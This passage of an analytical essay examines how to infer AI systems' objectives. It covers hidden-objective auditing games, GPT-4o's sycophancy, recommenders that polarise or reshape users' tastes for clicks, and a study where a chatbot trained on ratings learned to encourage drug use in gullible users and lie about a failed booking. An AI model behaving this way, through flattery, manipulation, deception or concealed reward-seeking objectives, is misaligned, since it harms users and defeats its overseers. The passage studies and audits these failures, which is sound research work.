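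These figures don't show that the program recovered the model's objective, because the researchers sorted the examples by toxicity before giving them to the program. A program that learns to separate toxic sentences from harmless ones will produce something like a toxicity score, whatever the model's training rewarded. A fairer test would be to give the program unsorted outputs from models trained on different objectives, such as formality or brevity, and check whether it finds the right objective for each.

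Two other results add to this doubt. First, the recovered rewards classified toxic sentences slightly better than the original reward did, so they cannot have been exact copies of it. Accuracy on human labels measures how well a reward detects toxicity, not how closely it matches the reward used in training. Second, the larger model, where recovery seemed to work best, had hardly changed in training, with its probability of toxic text falling only from 23.65 to 22.16 per cent.

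However, the method must depend to some extent on the trained model's outputs. When training with the original reward had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified only about half the sentences correctly, which is no better than guessing. But the examples in those cases often mixed toxic and harmless language, so any program that learned from them would have struggled.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found several rewards where they had planted only one. Eight versions of the reward, taken from different stages of a single fit, classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic language and others mainly rewarded clean language. They regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That is reasonable for training another model, but the variety is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what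 the existing model values. The versions could differ, for instance, on whether a very helpful answer is worth a small risk of offence.

### Hidden objectives and blind auditors

In the toxicity experiment, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model and asked people who did not know it to find it. Anthropic (2025), whose researchers ran the exercise, compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which the king divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him, and two of them, knowing what the test is for, tell him what he wants to hear.

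Marks and colleagues planted the objective in two stages. They first taught a language model that reward models mistakenly give higher scores to answers with certain features. They then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes. In situations unlike its training, the model also exploited mistakes that it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

This is strong evidence that the model had acquired something like a general objective. Suppose a model learns that reward models overrate answers containing a proverb, and starts adding proverbs although no training rewarded them. A goal of getting high scores would produce this behaviour once the model believed that proverbs earn them, but a collection of separate habits would not. The experiment therefore checked that the model had taken on the objective before asking anyone to find it, which many tests of planted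 goals fail to do.

Four teams then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders to break its internal activity into features.

None of these methods fits a utility function to choices, so the teams' success is not evidence that elicitation would have worked. A model that conceals its objective could also give misleading answers about which outcomes it prefers. To test elicitation, researchers could train a model to favour one country's companies and hide this. Another team could then fit utilities to the model's answers and to the recommendations it gives real or simulated customers.

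Later work has made it easier for others to run such tests. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public version of the model, which exploits biases in reward models and conceals this (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). *AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers give an AI agent different sets of tools to investigate them and compare how often it succeeds with each set. Some tools alter the prompt or begin the model's answer, while others inspect or change its internal activity. Testing many models matters because a method that finds one planted objective may not find others.

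### From planted goals to unplanned ones

A method that cannot find an objective researchers planted cannot be trusted to find one that arose by accident. Success is harder to interpret, because a planted objective may be easier to find than an accidental one. Researchers usually plant a single objective they can describe in a sentence, and train it in firmly enough to affect behaviour. An accidental objective may be weak, apply only in some situations, or conflict with other objectives.

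A planted goal may also leave unusual evidence. When researchers teach a model about an objective through text, an auditor may find that text by searching the training data. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin acquired its goal without any such text, so an auditor would probably have had to move the coin to discover the goal.

Tests with planted objectives can also reward a method that always concludes that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. Such a method would pass every test in which the system learned the planted objective, but it would fail on the CoinRun agent. Tests should therefore include systems that learned something other than what their training rewarded, with separate evidence of what they learned.

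Auditing games should also include systems with no planted goal. Participants otherwise have reason to expect a hidden objective, which auditors of ordinary systems do not. Suppose a method detects 90 per cent of hidden objectives and wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of systems without any. If half the systems it examines have a hidden objective, 90 per cent of its reports are correct. If only one system in 100 has one, about 8 per cent of its reports are correct.

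In a more realistic test, researchers would choose the possible goals but not which one the system learns. They could train many copies of a system in conditions where two goals earn the same reward, and have auditors predict which goal each copy has learned. They could then check the predictions by testing the copies in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour, as in CoinRun.

### What each result supports

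| Source | Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Ackerman | Fits predicted held-out choices with 0.944 accuracy | The fits predict further choices between described outcomes |
| Zhou and Ackerman | High-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons, and pleas for effort won 76.8% | Offering a preferred outcome as a prize improved writing little or not at all |
| Slama and colleagues | Preferences and advice on pairs correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 | A model's ranking of entities predicts its donation advice |
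| Slama and colleagues | Preferences and refusals correlated at 0.57 to 0.83 | Users who ask about low-ranked entities get more refusals, for reasons still unclear |
| Slama and colleagues | Accuracy in reading differed by under 1 point, with mixed directions | Preferences had little effect on reading accuracy |
| Abels and colleagues | Altruism was about one half in tests and near zero in games | Answers to such tests are a poor guide to play in these games |
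| Abels and colleagues | Estimates correlated with instructed priorities at 0.83 to 0.92 | The method recovers broad priorities better than exact weights |
| Abels and colleagues | Fits from one game usually matched or beat a perfect-planner benchmark in another | A fit can be useful in a similar game with the same instructions |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Recovered rewards classified 84.15% and 88.52% of sentences correctly | The method can learn a toxicity score from examples already sorted by toxicity |
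| Marks and colleagues | Three of four blind teams found the planted objective | Skilled auditors can find a strong hidden objective by methods other than fitting utilities |

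## When clicks show what is good for users

Companies that run feeds have to infer what users want from engagement, such as clicks, watch time and likes, much as an auditor has to infer an AI system's goals from its choices. Engineers often also treat engagement as a measure of how well off users are. That works for some kinds of content but not for others, and two feeds with identical engagement figures can affect their users very differently.

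### From clicks to a score

A typical feed predicts how likely a user is to do various things with a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + …

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. X, formerly Twitter, gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

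Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking one post and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. If likes have a weight of 1 and replies have a weight of 27, the post scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154. Another post has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. The second post ranks higher even though the user is only one-fifth as likely to like it, and the reply may well be a complaint.

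The score measures welfare only if people choose what is best for them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) divides this into the assumptions that each user has a single utility function representing how much they benefit from each option, and that they always pick the option with the highest utility. The weights also have to reflect how much each kind of engagement benefits the user.

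Even then, a click only shows that the user preferred one item to the others on offer. If users never see a post, their clicks can't show that they would have preferred it. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that the ranking made tweets that nobody had liked about 88 per cent less visible, though some of them may have had no likes because the ranking hid them.

### A model with two selves

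Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. Like the host, the company in their model wants its users to be happy but can see only what they do.

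Their model gives each user an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. They count only the reflective self's utility as the user's. Four numbers describe a session:

- The value *v* is the average benefit of an item while the reflective self still wants more.
- The span *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
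- The pull *p*, which they call "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave.
- The outside option *W* is what the user could have gained from the time elsewhere.

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs *W*. This gives

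expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It knows about the overrun and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Take a feed with a value of 3, a span of 0.8 and a pull of 0.5, and let the outside option be worth 1. Users want five items and overrun by one, so they consume six and gain 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. Now compare two possible updates to the feed:

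| Feed | Value | Span | Pull | Items consumed | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.857 | 11 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |

Both updates raise the average session from six items to 11, but one cuts the user's utility by more than half while the other more than doubles it. A company that measures only session length cannot distinguish between them.

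If the company keeps increasing the pull, its engagement figures improve steadily until sessions reach 15 items, where the overrun cancels everything the user gained. With any more pull, users stop coming and engagement falls to zero.

More pull can be good for users, because whatever makes an item hard to resist may also make it more enjoyable. Suppose value rises with pull, so that *v* = 3 + *p*, while the span stays at 0.8. Utility is 10 at zero pull, peaks at about 11.5 when the pull is 0.55, returns to 10 at 0.8, and reaches zero at about 0.94. Session length rises throughout, so a company that goes by session length will pass the peak without noticing.

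### What separates the two cases

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, the most engaging content must have either more pull or both a longer span and a lower value per item.

A longer span with a lower value can hurt even a user with no impulses. Raghavan (2022), in a short summary of the model, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. If one clear video with a value of 10 answers the question, the user watches it, leaves and is 9 better off. If the site offers only a series of confusing videos, the user may need five of them, each with a value of 2, and end up 5 better off. The site's watch time goes up, but its users take longer to learn the same thing.

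Engagement is a good guide to what benefits users when no available content has much pull and all of it has about the same value per item. Suppose the pull never exceeds 0.05 and the value always lies between 2.9 and 3.1. If the best feed for users has sessions of five items and a utility of about 10, the most engaging feed will give them at most about 1.2 less utility. These conditions must hold for everything the company could show, so a feed that is harmless today may become harmful once engineers search a larger catalogue for whatever keeps people longest.

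A company can learn more by changing the design and watching what happens, as an experimenter might to test for intention. If switching off autoplay cuts viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip probably has more pull. Reminders to take a break work in a similar way. Suppose that one item in ten is such a reminder, with no value and no pull, and that a user who wanted more before it nearly always still wants more after it (a span of 0.98). In the feed that is harder to put down, the reminders shorten the average session from 11 items to about nine and raise utility from 4 to 6. In the original feed, they lower utility slightly, from 9 to 8.5, because there was little overrun to prevent.

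The model makes the generous assumption that users correctly predict how much the app will benefit them. People who underestimate their overrun could keep coming back even though the app leaves them worse off, and the company would see no sudden loss of users to warn it. The model also leaves out feeds that change what their users like.

### Temptation and the alternatives

Anwar and colleagues apply a similar idea to how users choose between items. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and their options always include something outside the platform.

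Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, serious film | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| A sitcom | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling on the phone | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |

If a service recommends only the film, this user will choose the phone instead and get an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the sitcom, the user gets 5. On a plane without a phone signal, the user would watch the film and get 9 if it were the only recommendation, but would pick the sitcom and get 5 if the service offered both. One of the three researchers kept a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months, returned it unwatched, and later saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

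So recommending what is best for people can fail as badly as recommending what they click on. The service needs to know what its users would otherwise be doing. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be none. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) apply this to a travel recommender that suggests an outing only if it is likely enough to be worth the journey. They tested it on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real person's afternoon would have gone without the recommendation.

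Anwar and colleagues report that their recommender did better than others that did not account for temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The MovieLens result is encouraging but indirect, because the researchers had to estimate enrichment, which nobody can observe. They also say that their model suits services like Netflix better than social networks, where users see a post as soon as it appears in the feed and have little chance to choose.

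### What Twitter users said they wanted

The models show that engagement and welfare can diverge, but finding out whether they do requires evidence other than engagement. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

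Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the engagement ranking would beat one from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the engagement ranking did worse by 0.18 standard deviations, so its tweet would win about 45 times in 100. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, yet users wanted the tweets it chose barely more overall, and wanted its political tweets less.

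The engagement ranking also favoured angry tweets. The anger expressed was higher by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and by 0.75 among political ones. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading these tweets. They also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but more happiness too.

The researchers then built a third feed for each user by keeping the ten tweets the user most wanted from the same pool of about 20. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. Most of the change in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. There may have been few polite tweets from opponents to keep, since the pool was small and half of it was picked for engagement.

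These results are better evidence of what users want than of what is good for them. People can want to see news that upsets them, and their mood just after reading a tweet may not last. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study assessed each of them at a single moment.

To compare X feeds with users' values, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users in September and October 2024 how important they found 19 values, such as caring and tradition, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values common in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values that the ranking promoted, so the ranking tended to promote what mattered less to them. The correlation with promoted values was lower for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans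 (−0.041), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Likes and reposts correlated with users' values at 0.22 to 0.41, but replies barely correlated with them (0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the heavy weight on replies then brings them more such posts. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that changes the weight on replies. The study was observational, and this part of it relied on 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, so there may have been only about 65 of them.

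At least one change seems to do companies little harm. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and others in which moving posts hostile to political opponents further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts.

### Measuring engagement without claiming welfare

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million American Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4 per cent if Netflix went back to the kind of recommender it used ten years earlier, by 12 per cent if it recommended whatever was popular, and by 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random. In a randomised experiment that changed how prominently Netflix showed different categories, the model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of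 0.86 with the actual shifts.

They did not draw a conclusion about welfare from these percentages. They say that better retention should partly reflect benefits to users, but that the same rise in viewing could have different causes, which affect users differently. Their model does not separate these causes. A recommendation might save someone 20 minutes of searching for a film, or keep them up until two in the morning.

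Researchers have been more willing to infer benefits from behaviour in shopping. Uğurel and Yabe describe a large field experiment by Donnelly and others, who estimated that personalised rankings gave consumers substantial gains over a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Economists usually calculate such gains from what people buy, which assumes that purchases reveal benefits. That assumption is easier to accept for buying a sofa than for watching the next video, because a sofa costs money and few people buy one without thinking about it.

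Experiments that take the product away give more direct evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who agreed to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some of them seemed happier. If time spent on these services measured welfare, people who gave them up should have been worse off.

### Other signals

Surveys are an alternative to clicks. Companies already ask some users how interested they are in a post, train models to predict the answers, and use the predictions in rankings. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts met to discuss such signals at seven large platforms and agreed that the signals can improve retention.

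Even a small survey can help a company interpret its engagement data. In the two-selves model, if satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. The company could keep recommending it and help people stop sooner.

But few people answer surveys, and those who have quit the service don't answer them. Temptation may also affect the answers. Anwar and colleagues assume only that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. In the example above, raising that weight from 0.4 to 0.5 still leaves the sitcom rated higher, at 5.5 to the film's 5. The film gets the higher rating only when the weight on enrichment is above about 0.56.

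Pressing a "show me less" button is a more deliberate decision than watching, so it is probably better evidence of what the reflective self wants. But people seldom press the button. A user who doesn't press it may like the post or may not have noticed the button, and a user who does may be tired of the author rather than the subject. According to Milli and colleagues, studies have found that users often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want, even with such controls.

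Without a button, users can only steer a feed by ignoring what it offers. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a distracting singer. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes whenever she starts one of the singer's songs and for 10 minutes whenever she starts a calm one. A service that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she refuses more than two-thirds of the time. Each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have enjoyed, so refusing is worthwhile only if she cares enough about later recommendations. Shirali proves that a small extra effort, such as a click that brings no benefit in itself, can greatly reduce how much she needs to care about them, because she can show the service what she wants while she keeps listening.

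Return visits are harder to produce by impulse than another minute of scrolling. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, model the rate at which a user comes back as

base rate + Σ (*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*t*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*t*))

The sum runs over past sessions, and *t* is the time since each one. The *a*₁ term is the effect of impulse, and the *a*₂ term is the effect of real benefit. The researchers assume that impulse fades faster, so *b*₁ is larger than *b*₂. If *b*₁ is 1 per day and *b*₂ is 0.1 per day, the effect of impulse halves in about 17 hours and the effect of benefit in about a week. Under this assumption and some mild conditions, they prove that a company with enough data on visits could separate the two effects. They tested the method only on synthetic data.

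The assumption fails for habits that last. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model, and a company that used the model could mistake an addict's daily visits for a sign of daily benefit. The company could also undervalue anything that solves a problem permanently, because a user whose problem is solved, like the one who found the clear tutorial, has no reason to come back.

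A company could also try to infer a reward function from everything its users do, allowing for their errors, as Evans and colleagues did with the simulated diners. But a log of someone watching gossip videos every night is equally consistent with a person who loves gossip and a person who would rather be asleep. The company needs evidence from outside the log, such as a survey or an experiment with autoplay, to tell which is true.

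### Chat assistants trained on approval

Developers of chat assistants rely on a similar proxy. They ask people which of two answers is better, or collect ratings from users, and train the model to produce answers that people would approve of. Many use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the comparisons into a reward. Shirali points out that training on approval assumes people approve of what is in their interests.

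That assumption failed publicly in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April, and within days people were complaining that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

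The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and had no specific test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

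OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, the case shows that a model can do better in a trial measuring approval even though its developer soon decides it is bad for users.

The two-selves model explains only part of this failure. A user may approve of flattery on impulse, but a user told that a weak business plan is brilliant may also approve after careful thought, because they don't know the plan is weak. A satisfaction survey that evening would give the same misleading result as the thumbs-up. To detect the harm, OpenAI would have to ask again once the user had tried the plan, or have someone who understood the business judge the answer.

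Conversation length is no better a measure of what is good for users. Shirali notes that a long conversation may help a student but waste the time of an engineer who wants a quick answer, and that a therapy chatbot could prolong sessions by offering validation while delaying real progress.

### Whether satisfied preferences are welfare

The remedies so far mostly try to find out what people really prefer. Researchers usually justify recommender systems by saying that these systems satisfy users' preferences and so make users better off. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) make the more basic objection that researchers have no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and so cannot say which preferences matter for welfare.

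Even a preference that survives careful thought may have little to do with the person's own good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that you meet a stranger on a train and come to hope she recovers from an illness. If she recovers years later and you never hear of it, your preference has been satisfied, but it is hard to believe your life has gone better. Other preferences depend on mistakes, as when someone wants to see more about a diet that is making them ill.

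Philosophers have proposed several alternatives. Hedonists say that welfare consists of pleasant experience and the absence of suffering. Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether they want them or not. Others say that welfare consists of satisfying preferences, but only those a person would have if well informed. These accounts can disagree about the same feed. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from users' wishes made people less angry, which a hedonist would count in their favour. Those feeds also showed people fewer tweets from political opponents, which an objective-list theorist who values understanding other people's views might count against them.

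The usual defence of relying on clicks is that ignoring them is paternalistic. Engineers who decide that a user's choices don't reflect the user's interests are substituting their judgement for the user's, and they know very little about that person's life. A nurse who watches an hour of celebrity gossip after a night shift may need that. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, but people's plans for themselves can be too strict as well as too lax.

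This objection is strongest against a company that overrides both what its users do and what they say they want. It is much weaker against a break reminder that users switch on, or a ranking that gives more weight to their survey answers. A feed has to put something at the top, and a company that counts clicks and ignores surveys is also deciding which of its users' choices to respect.

People can be entitled to make choices that are bad for them, as smokers are, and we can respect those choices without believing they are good for the person. A company could therefore use the objection to argue that its users' freedom is a reason to show them what they click on, but it would still need other evidence before claiming that the clicks show they are better off.

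## What a recommender trained on clicks can be said to intend

Two feeds that both maximise clicks can work in very different ways. They may show the same reader different stories, and one may intend something that the other does not, depending on how far ahead each looks.

### Three designs with one objective

Suppose three companies ask their engineers for as many clicks as possible, and the engineers build three recommenders:

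- The ranker learns from a log of past visits to predict whether a user will click an item. On each visit it shows the item with the highest predicted chance.
- The one-step learner experiments. It shows an item, records whether the user clicks, and adjusts its choices to get more clicks on the current visit. Clicks on later visits count for nothing.
- The planner also learns by experiment, but it adds up clicks over many visits. It can give up a click today to gain two next week.

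Researchers often call the one-step learner "myopic" and the planner a reinforcement learning recommender, although both learn from rewards.

### An item that changes its audience

In a simple example, a user visits three times and the catalogue has two items, A and B. The user clicks A with probability 0.5 on any visit. The user clicks B with probability 0.4 the first time it appears and 0.7 after that, because seeing B makes the user like it more, whether or not they click.

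The one-step learner shows a new user A, because the expected clicks on a first visit are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The ranker does too, if its log separates first-time viewers of B from the rest. The planner shows B on all three visits, because the expected total is 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.8 clicks for B and 1.5 for A.

An experimenter can test whether the change of taste is a reason for the planner's choice by blocking the change, or by ensuring that it happens after the first visit regardless of what the user sees.

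| Conditions | A, A, A | B, B, B | A, B, B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing B changes the user's taste | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | B, B, B |
| The taste cannot change | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | A, A, A |
| The taste changes after the first visit regardless | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | A, B, B |

If the change of taste is blocked, B yields only 1.2 clicks and the planner returns to A. If the change is guaranteed, the planner shows A first and benefits from the new taste afterwards. Since the planner no longer has a reason to show B on the first visit in either case, the intervention test implies that it intended the change of taste as a means to clicks.

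A trained network may keep showing B to newcomers because it learned to do so under the old conditions, so the experimenter may have to retrain a copy under the new ones to see any difference.

### The same change as a side effect

If B's first click probability rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and nothing else changes, the one-step learner shows B, because 0.55 is more than 0.5, and the user's taste changes just as before. The learner would make the same first choice whether the change in taste were blocked or guaranteed. It counts only today's click, which tomorrow's taste cannot affect, so the change is a side effect. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility.

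With these numbers, the planner's intentions are harder to identify. It expects 1.95 clicks from showing B throughout. If the experimenter blocks the change in taste, B still yields 1.65, which beats A. If the experimenter guarantees the change, starting with A yields 1.9, which is still less than 1.95. Neither intervention alters the planner's choice. But if the experimenter guarantees both the new taste and a 0.55 chance of a first click, starting with A also yields 1.95, so the planner no longer has a reason to prefer B. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends both the new taste and the first click, though changing one thing at a time would not show this. Bob likewise intended both the insurance money and the loss of Alice's car when he hated her enough.

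Tastes can also shift by accident. With the original numbers, the one-step learner normally shows newcomers A, but it has to show B occasionally to measure how often people click it. If it shows B on one visit in 20, about 92 per cent of users will have seen B within 50 visits, and from then on B is the better choice for them.

The ranker can have the same effect without experimenting. Suppose its log doesn't record who had already seen B, so the ranker estimates a single click rate for everyone. That estimate exceeds 0.5 if more than a third of the recorded showings went to people who already had the taste. The ranker then shows B to newcomers because it overestimates their click rate, without any plan for their future, and they acquire the taste too.

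### Experiments on influencing users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a system built to look one step ahead can be relied on to do so. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the system's results, and "revealed" if training would tend to teach that behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". In the first example, the incentive to give users a taste for B is hidden, because doing so would raise any recommender's long-run clicks but training would not tend to teach it to the one-step learner.

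One of their tests was a game with two moves. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round, so it resembles showing B to a newcomer. A learner that counts only the current round should not cooperate, and ordinary one-step learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the copying took place, so cooperation spread, even though each learner was still trained only on the current round's score.

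Another common method, Q-learning, failed the test in three of five runs without any copying. It cooperated in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of rounds, although the researchers had set it to ignore later rewards. Q-learning estimates the average score for each move. A learner that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the average for cooperating included a bonus from the earlier cooperation. The ranker with the incomplete log makes a similar error when it credits B with clicks from people whom B has already changed.

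Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender learned to predict clicks. They designed the simulation so that a story in the top position always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often when the site served their interests. Users' interests changed even with ordinary training. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further.

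A company might run several rankers for a month and keep the one with the most clicks. Each ranker predicts only the next click, but the company may choose the one that changes its users' tastes most. That change would then help explain why the company uses this ranker, but it would not be a reason for any particular ranking.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a planner to recommend 30 political articles in a row. Their five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Showing left- or right-wing users an article from the other side made them more likely to click articles from their own side later, a simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media had found.

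The planner learned to test which side a user was on, then spend much of the second quarter of the session showing articles from the opposite side, and then mostly show articles from the user's own side. At the start, left- and right-wing users clicked opposing articles only one time in ten, so the second stage made sense mainly as preparation for the third. The planner showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise.

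The planner gained surprisingly little by polarising users. A crude alternative that recommended the first ten articles at random, and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards, though its random phase may have polarised some users by chance. The planner still learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations cannot change preferences. This definition correctly includes the planner in the first example, but taken literally it also includes the one-step learner. Once an accidental trial has given a user a taste for B, the learner shows B, whereas it would have shown A if tastes were fixed. The learner is responding to a taste that it changed by accident. Guaranteeing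 that the taste will change whatever the system shows separates the two systems, because the planner then stops showing B on the first visit, while the learner's first choice stays the same.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a one-step recommender with a planner on the same simulated users. These users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving them towards those tastes. Both systems shifted users this way, but the planner did so much more strongly and got more engagement, scoring 7.49 against 5.71.

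The researchers then scored the same recommendations by users' original tastes. The one-step system scored 1.99 and the planner −0.08, so by those tastes users were getting almost nothing from the planner. This doesn't prove that the change was bad for them, since people can be glad to have acquired a taste. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure as a reason to investigate. When they penalised the planner for departing from users' original tastes, and from the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21. Its engagement fell to 5.28, about 30 per cent lower than before and below that of the unpenalised one-step system, which a company might consider a substantial loss.

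Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later extended the question to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Despite earlier safety training, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, and to claim that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

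In one set of conversations, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were gullible people who would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. These conversations lasted one turn, so a system that maximises only its next reward can learn to manipulate people if manipulation increases that reward.

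The scenarios differ in what the chatbot could be said to intend. The user who wants to take drugs approves of the encouragement immediately, and any later relapse has no effect on the rating, so it would be a side effect. In a scenario about advice, the simulated user might try smoking, enjoy it, and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Getting the user to smoke would then be a means to a better rating, though damage to the user's health would not. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario is unrealistic. In the booking scenario, the approval depends on the user believing the lie. An experimenter could let users see the error message and check whether the chatbot stopped lying.

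Asking the chatbot for its reasons would be a poor substitute for such tests. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately, some of the reasoning looked like a strategy for manipulating the user, but most of it justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

### What is known about real feeds

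All four studies used simulated users. In the studies of recommenders, the researchers also decided how recommendations would change them, so the results show what training can produce when such an effect exists, but not how large the effect is in real users or how often real feeds exploit it.

Companies use reinforcement learning in recommenders. Carroll and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta, and Kasirzadeh and Evans mention Facebook. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

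A company could investigate this by training two copies of its recommender, one rewarded only for the current visit and one for many visits, and comparing what they show new users. Items that only the second copy recommends, even though they get fewer immediate clicks, would deserve a closer look. This is harder for outsiders. A formula that adds up predicted likes and replies, as Twitter's did in 2023, looks like a ranker. But if engineers chose its weights based on what brought people back over several months, the formula could favour long-run engagement without the system doing any planning.

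### Judging the four claims

People make four claims about a news feed, ranging from the claim that it acts as if it valued clicks to the claim that it intends to harm its users. The evidence needed to support these claims depends on how the feed is designed.

| Claim | Ranker | One-step learner | Planner |
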